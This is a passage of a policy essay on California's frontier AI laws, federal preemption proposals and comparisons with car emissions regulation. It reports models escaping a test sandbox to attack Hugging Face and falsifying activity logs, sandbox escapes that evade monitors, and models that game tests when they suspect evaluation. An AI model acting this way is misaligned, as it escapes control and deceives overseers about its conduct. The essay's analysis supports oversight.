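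The whistleblower rules bar frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These protections cover only people whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

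The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends this light approach. It argues that disclosure leaves room for experiments, while rigid technical requirements or approval before release would not. California's history gives this some support, since the fuel cutoff valve looked like a good remedy for smog until better measurements came in. A state that fixed its AI tests too early could make the same kind of mistake.

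But disclosure is useful only if someone can check whether it is true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

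### Who runs the law

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries. From January 2027 it must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymize the information, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out. OES can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot get them through a records request.

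Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta has said that his office is "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His examples were chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes different skills from investigating those cases.

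Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. This is the law's main protection against an outdated threshold. Companies may learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than American ones. But the department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the number, whereas CARB revised its own electric car quota several times.

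| Power | CARB, for cars | State bodies, for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set numerical limits | Yes | No, companies choose their own thresholds |
| Prescribe the test | Yes | No |
| Test the product | Yes, in its own laboratory | No |
| Approve the product before sale | Yes | No, companies publish a report by the time of release |
| Collect information from companies | Yes | Yes, through OES |
| Seek penalties | Yes | Yes, through the attorney general |

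SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. An unpaid group of 14 is meant to design it and report through the Government Operations Agency by January 1, 2027, according to the law and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The cluster would give the state some of the hardware that a testing laboratory needs, but its stated purpose is to support research and innovation, and the law gives it no role in checking companies' models.

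### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

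This looks like the type of event SB 53 was written for, since a model escaped its developer's control and attacked someone else. But on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody reported any injuries from the Hugging Face intrusion, and its known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

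KQED took that exception to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is open to dispute, because the exception is for tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which looks like deceiving the developer. But METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified, and the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The larger problem is that the company first decides whether an incident is reportable, so doubtful cases are likely to go unreported.

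OES responded that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, because an office that received thousands of minor reports would struggle to find the important ones. But the threshold leaves out near misses, from which a regulator could learn before anyone got hurt. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that earlier drafts of the bill required companies to report more, and warned that the narrower requirements might leave governments less able to address future harms.

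Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI let in. The investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. California had no power over OpenAI comparable to CARB's power to withhold certification from Volkswagen.

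State officials used their general powers. Bonta announced an investigation, and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases of AI agents acting without authorization.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he said so, and an annual audit could easily have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about. His point about timing is stronger. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy roughly two years ahead, so by the summer of 2026 the state would have had some experience with mandatory audits. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thought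 the federal government was the right place to regulate AI. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

### The first year's record

There is little other public information about SB 53's first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first OES report is not due until 2027.

The most detailed assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026). They describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits, it may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They call it a critical first step and credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

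The study also concludes that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some basic questions are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how OES should sort through incident reports. These criticisms carry extra weight because the study's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report on which the law is based. The law was intended to produce evidence, but it did not require the company involved in the most important AI incident of its first year to report it.

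### Private verifiers

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to supply some of the missing verification. SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing a model's risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The agency originally had until 2028 to set the rules for designation and until 2029 to set up the registry. On September 18, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved these deadlines up to May and December 2027, respectively.

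SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. A press release on the California Senate website from State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also calls the framework voluntary. The law gives companies one modest incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can consider that the model was audited under the state's standards, though this does not settle the case.

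An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, applicants to become verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent. Two verifiers could therefore test the same model differently and disagree about it. In 1967, Congress barred states from certifying cars partly to avoid that kind of result.

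The company being assessed can pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the outcome. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but another remains because a verifier that fails a client may not be hired again. The agency can suspend or remove verifiers whose conflicts impair their independence, and verifiers must report changes in their funding every year. Their annual reports cover methods and governance, but the law does not require them to publish their findings on any particular model.

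### Would a state laboratory do better?

Regulation can be strong even when private parties do the testing. Carmakers do much of their own certification testing, but regulators write the procedure and decide who passes. SB 813 lets the state choose the examiners but leaves the examination to them, and a company can still release its model after an unfavorable result.

Verifiers have some advantages over a state laboratory. They can pay more than the state's salary scale allows, and several of them can try different methods while researchers are still working out which tests are good. A single state laboratory might settle on a poor test and then defend it. It would also be hard to staff. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works at OES, but another co-writer has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Three cases prove very little,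 but they do show that AI companies also hire people who do this work.

A state laboratory would have no clients to lose, and the government would keep the knowledge it built up. CARB's engineers relied on that kind of knowledge to judge Volkswagen's excuses. When OES receives a summary that describes a model as posing little risk, it has no laboratory of its own to check this.

Both kinds of tester need access. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen could rent its cars, and outsiders can often test a released AI model in much the same way. But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved a model that the company had not yet released. Only OpenAI could let anyone examine it, so a laboratory without a legal right to inspect unreleased models would have needed the company's permission.

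### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on several ideas he had previously rejected or left out, including a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) linked this change of mind to growing public alarm after the hacking incidents. The order suggested that verifiers might work inside developers' offices, check the developers' published frameworks and confirm that the kill switch worked. It also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include various kinds of loss of control.

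The recommendations, released on November 18, would give California several powers that SB 53 lacks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

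These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California would make verification compulsory within two years of enacting a law that did not require it.

The proposals rely on independent organizations for testing, but the state would still need its own experts to write sound standards and recognize a bad audit. The shutdown power would be the hardest to use, because officials might have a few hours to decide whether to switch off a product that millions of people use, while the company's engineers told them it was safe. A proposed ballot initiative would have given this kind of work to a new, independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over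 frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The governor's office's summary of the November proposals lists powers the state should have but does not mention a new agency to use them.

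## Federal preemption proposals for AI and the absence of a waiver

California can carry out the proposals of November 2026 only if Congress leaves states free to regulate frontier AI. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, starting with a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all of them. None of these attempts has succeeded, and the three leading frontier bills in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force. But if a later Congress preempts state AI laws, California will have nothing like the waiver that lets it set its own vehicle emissions rules.

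### What the Clean Air Act gave California

Because Congress has not preempted California's AI laws, the state needs no waiver to enforce them, which gives it more freedom to regulate AI than cars. It waited about 19 months for the EPA's permission to enforce Advanced Clean Cars II, whereas SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it.

SB 53 is also harder for Congress to cancel than the car waivers were. Congress used the Congressional Review Act against the waivers, but that act covers only actions by federal agencies, and no federal agency ever approved SB 53. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to displace it, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. The main exception is a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority but is supposed to contain only budget measures.

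Section 209 probably also protects California's car standards from lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can use its power over interstate commerce to permit state laws that courts would otherwise strike down. In 1945, for example, it left the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states, and a year later the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers had to pay. The Court has since required that such permission be unmistakably clear. A waiver very likely qualifies, because Congress knew that California's standards would impose costs on carmakers in Michigan and let the state set them anyway. SB 53 has no such protection, because courts don't treat Congress's failure to preempt a state law as permission.

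Other states can copy SB 53 without an equivalent of section 177. Their laws don't have to match California's, but so far they mostly do. The Carnegie Endowment found in July 2025 that frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan shared a core of transparency rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the transparency provisions that California, New York and Illinois later enacted as substantially identical. A company can therefore use much the same documents in all three states. But Illinois also requires outside audits, and New York lets its financial regulator write some further rules.

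### Whether the Commerce Clause threatens SB 53

The best guide is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against pork producers who had challenged California's Proposition 12. Voters passed the measure in 2018, and it bans the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs lived in pens too small to turn around in. Farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat, so most of the cost fell outside the state.

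The producers argued that a state may not control how people do business in other states, even indirectly. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Many state laws affect business elsewhere, so a rule against all of them would have endangered much ordinary regulation. The producers did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers, an argument that would probably have won them the case.

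The producers also relied on an older test, under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices voted to dismiss this claim, but for different reasons. Three of them thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The other four justices would have let the case continue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted to dismiss but agreed with those four that the burden was substantial, so a majority of the Court held that view even though the producers lost.

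SB 53 should pass this test fairly easily. It treats developers alike wherever they are based and mainly requires them to publish and send documents, which costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Many of the companies it regulates are also in California, where they can lobby the legislature. New York's law mostly regulates companies from another state, but after *Ross* that alone is unlikely to defeat it.

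The powers that California's governor proposed in November are more open to legal challenge. Proposition 12 regulated only sales in California, but an order to shut a model down everywhere would cut off users in Ohio, and a cap on using AI to design its successors could restrict research at a laboratory in Texas. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an earlier case about a state law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. California could probably order a company to stop serving Californians, and it has a reasonable claim to regulate work done within its borders. Beyond that, it would be much safer with express permission from Congress. The lack of such permission therefore matters little for a disclosure law but a great deal for powers like CARB's control over what companies may sell.

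### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget reconciliation bill that barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recounts how the ban's supporters later renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted generally applicable laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. They also tied it to new federal broadband money, which made it look more like a budget measure. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

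Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, objected mainly that the ban would have removed a very broad category of state law and put nothing in its place. Congress had deregulated by preemption before, but more narrowly. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but states could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who paid for damaged luggage.

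In November 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, again without success. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't preempt a state law by order, so the task force has to rely on the Constitution, including the dormant Commerce Clause, or on statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to pass a preemption statute. The statute would stop states from regulating AI development but leave them general laws, such as those against fraud.

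In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal rules. The draft would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, frontier developers would face federal transparency rules, incident reporting and independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, would receive $100 million a year and the power to write regulations.

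The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock (2026) argued that courts would probably apply this to any law that regulated development in practice, whatever its stated subject. He cited a different pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. California lost *Harris* and won *Ross* largely because Congress had preempted state rules only in *Harris*.

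On Bullock's reading, the draft might preempt a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) itself listed two California laws, besides the state's frontier safety law, that the draft would preempt at least in part. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the other makes large AI companies watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. This supports Bullock's view that the draft went well beyond catastrophic risk, though some commentators thought it reached only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

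The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. The summary listed SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would have kept their general laws, laws protecting minors and rules for people and companies that use AI.

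That version would have preempted most of SB 53. California's voluntary scheme for AI auditors would probably have survived because it imposes no obligation on developers, and the state's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas. The compulsory testing Newsom proposed in November would almost certainly have been barred. It is less clear whether a state could have had the power to shut down a model, since this is neither disclosure nor auditing.

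The narrower bill won over some critics but not all. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would have been sensible because the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

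Other drafts still included broader preemption through the fall. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also have overridden some state AI laws.

By December the leading bills had dropped preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would set minimum federal standards without preempting stronger state laws.

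| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable |

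Hashim and his colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", but it may not last. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto what they pass. Preemption is the obvious concession for Republicans to seek in return for their support.

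### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains a model once and offers it across the country. If California sets rules for that training, people in Ohio get a model made to rules they had no vote on. Ohio made the same complaint about cars. The complaint is somewhat stronger for AI, because carmakers could build a separate version for the other states.

When state rules differ, companies also tend to follow the strictest one. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company operating in both will plan around 72 hours, so New York's legislature has in effect set California's deadline too. State rules can also conflict. If one state required companies to publish their tests for dangerous biological knowledge and another forbade it because the tests might help someone build a weapon, no company could obey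 both. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

National security strengthens the argument because federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state cannot obtain, and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock points out that the government was improvising with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. He thinks Congress needs to provide a proper system, which a patchwork of state laws could not do.

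He also argues that Washington needs to start building expertise now. If AI becomes dangerous enough to need strict regulation within the next ten years, the federal government will almost certainly have to provide it, and an agency can't acquire the necessary skills in a few months. State laws already show the problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers also choose and pay these auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in California's voluntary scheme. Bullock says xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory description of its safety practices. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such documents.

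A bad state law can be difficult to undo once companies have built their operations around it. Bullock accepts that premature regulation can do this kind of damage, but in 2025 he doubted that state AI laws had yet seriously burdened anyone.

These are good reasons to have a federal regulator but weaker reasons to stop states from regulating as well. The argument about expertise, in particular, supports federal spending, which doesn't require California to stop doing anything. Bullock thinks no state agency can realistically match federal agencies at complex rulemaking, but CARB has come close in its own field. Running CARB costs more than five times the $100 million a year proposed for CAISI. His claim is stronger if he means that no state could do this for AI soon, since CARB took decades to grow.

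The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also partly hypothetical for now, because the three main laws have nearly identical transparency requirements. It will become more serious if states start to require their own tests, a problem Congress faced with cars in 1967.

But a single national rule also depends on one agency's willingness to enforce it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would have overseen the system under the June draft, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. If the federal regulator loses interest, states can still act under a federal floor, but under a ceiling no one can until Congress changes the law.

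### Proposals for sharing authority

The simplest compromise is a federal floor, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has supported for AI. It would protect people in states that never pass an AI law, but companies would still face a patchwork of stricter state rules.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement called "conditional preemption", in which states would keep their authority as long as their rules met a federal baseline. Hung bases this on section 110 of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets national air quality standards and each state writes its own plan for meeting them. He also suggests waivers like those that let states depart from federal rules to try new approaches in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

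Section 209 differs from both models because it lets one state set stricter standards for a product, whereas section 110 gives every state a role and a Medicaid waiver can permit many kinds of departures. Hung's models suit the problems he has in mind, such as discrimination in hiring and predictive policing, where a city or state can judge how people are using AI locally. Boston and Phoenix may reasonably want different rules for facial recognition, but they have much less reason to want different rules about whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

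Hung also doubts that the ten-year ban would have been constitutional, because it removed state authority without putting any federal regulation in its place. He is probably wrong. The Airline Deregulation Act removed state authority over fares and routes in much the same way, and the Supreme Court treated it as ordinary preemption in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), because the act gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A court could have read the AI ban the same way. Hung's stronger argument is that Congress would have lost the chance to learn from the states.

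Bullock also wants Congress to learn from the states, but he would have Congress preempt gradually, with each federal law displacing only state laws on the subject it regulates. A federal transparency law, for example, would replace SB 53's transparency rules and nothing else. He supports this with the history of electricity, which cities regulated before states took over. Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Nobody in the 1880s could have known which level of government should license electricians and which should set wholesale prices.

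He considers even three years a long time to preempt state laws on a technology that changes so fast, and in 2025 he suggested two years. He worried about the June draft mainly because it would have blocked laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. But he said that replacing the state frontier laws with equally strong federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to that compromise.

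That version let states share in enforcement instead of rulemaking. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a violation that lasted a month, the maximum would have been about $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. California would have lost the power to write its own rules but could have sought larger penalties under the federal ones. State enforcement would also have limited the damage if a federal administration didn't want to enforce the law, but not if it weakened the rules.

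OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass closely matching laws that add up to a national standard. This resembles states adopting California's car standards under section 177, but no statute governs it. It has worked reasonably well so far, and the June draft takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Federal officials similarly borrowed from CARB's car rules. But voluntary matching lasts only as long as no state wants to go further, and California now does. Companies also benefit when states match a light law, because each new copy makes the existing version harder to change.

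### What an AI version of section 209 would have to specify

A waiver would be useful only if Congress set a ceiling on state regulation, since a federal floor would let California adopt stricter rules without permission. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling in its three areas, but it offered states no waiver. If Congress wanted national uniformity but also wanted to let one state regulate first, it would have to write a waiver provision, and the text of section 209 of the Clean Air Act would be only a partial guide.

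A federal AI law with a waiver like California's would first have to specify which states could qualify. In 1967 Congress set a cutoff date for vehicle emissions rules that only California met. For frontier AI laws, a cutoff of October 2025 would again single out California, which had just enacted SB 53, while one at the end of 2026 would also admit New York and Illinois. Choosing California alone would limit the number of rulebooks to two. But the best justification for its car exemption was its unusually bad air, and AI poses no comparable danger specific to California. A model that helps someone build a weapon is just as dangerous to people in Chicago. California's claim would have to rest on having the companies, the engineers and the earliest law. These are reasons to think it could regulate well, so a waiver might reasonably require the state to show first that it had a competent agency.

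Congress would then need a test for approving the state's rules. Suppose federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and California wanted quarterly audits but allowed 15 days for reports. A test like section 209's would apply to the package as a whole, but there is no agreed way to calculate whether more frequent audits make up for slower reports. Congress could instead require every California rule to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart, as it did for cars until 1977. That would be easier to apply, but it would stop the state from replacing a federal requirement with a less strict one that worked better.

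The most sensitive choice is who would grant the waiver. The Commerce Department is the natural candidate because all three December bills would house the new regulator there. California would have real independence if the department had to accept the state's reasonable judgments, as the EPA does, but the waiver would add little to the department's own rules if it could refuse whenever it disagreed. Under either standard, the law would need a deadline, which section 209 lacks, because a long delay could defeat most AI rules. Congress could make the waiver take effect automatically if the department had not decided within, say, 60 days.

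Congress could also settle some of the disputes over the car waivers. It could state that an approved rule is valid under the Commerce Clause, that other states may adopt the rule only in identical form, and that a waiver is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Without the last provision, a later majority might try to cancel an AI waiver as easily as Congress canceled the three waivers for cars and trucks.

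## Measurement, market access and speed of change in the two industries

California would need more than permission from Congress to regulate frontier AI the way CARB regulates cars. CARB could also measure emissions, keep a failing car off the market, count on other states to follow, and give manufacturers years to comply. Frontier AI differs in each respect, though some of the differences are smaller than they look and a few favor the state.

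### What the tests measure

Any competent laboratory that runs the same fixed test on a car should measure about the same emissions in grams per mile. Regulators also know roughly how those emissions affect people, because Haagen-Smit's experiments linked exhaust to ozone and ozone to stinging eyes. In contrast, nobody can yet convert an AI model's score on a hacking test into the probability of a damaging attack.

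The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published new results on December 2, 2026, on how likely monitors are to catch an AI agent misbehaving (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A monitor is typically another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In the technical paper behind the results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

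In an AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

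The 45 percent excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16 percent of the time (0.36 × 0.45 = 0.162). A hypothetical earlier model that never refused and succeeded in 14 percent of its runs would look less than a third as dangerous as Mythos 5.2 if refusals were excluded, but almost as dangerous if they were counted. Both measures are reasonable, since the first describes what a model can do and the second what it tends to do, but a regulator setting a legal limit would have to choose between them.

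Even the amount of computing power used to train a model, which determines which companies SB 53 covers, is hard to check from outside. Using a model does not reveal that amount, whereas anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of AI rules and commitments, used estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for the law, so either the estimates miss some models or Anthropic is complying before it has to.

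Regulators once didn't know what to measure in cars either. In 1943 nobody could have written a sensible exhaust limit, and Los Angeles spent years pursuing the wrong pollutants. A regulator can standardize the conditions of a test before anyone agrees on a passing score. The European Union has started to do this in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, the code calls for evaluators to have enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and versions with few safeguards. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. These conditions would make companies' results easier to compare, though they don't settle how much risk a regulator should accept.

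### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesels detected the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. AI models, too, increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The evidence on whether models act on such suspicions is less consistent.

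In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior had changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model acted better or worse than it would have otherwise.

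A smaller experiment did find a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a regulator that announced its test with such a sentence would have recorded about a fifth of Fable 5.2's true rate of cheating.

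OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This differs from peralice's finding, but the two may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

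This may somewhat reassure anyone who fears that models behave well only when observed. But a test that makes models look worse than they are still gives regulators a poor guide to how they behave in use.

Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software deliberately, so the law could forbid it and prosecutors could punish the company. AI models' awareness of tests seems to come with general capability, so a ban would have no obvious target. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

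CARB's remedy of changing the test and measuring cars on the road would partly work for AI. A regulator could vary its tests and compare the results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But they could see how OpenAI's models behaved in production, and an outsider would need the company's records to make that comparison.

### Getting to market

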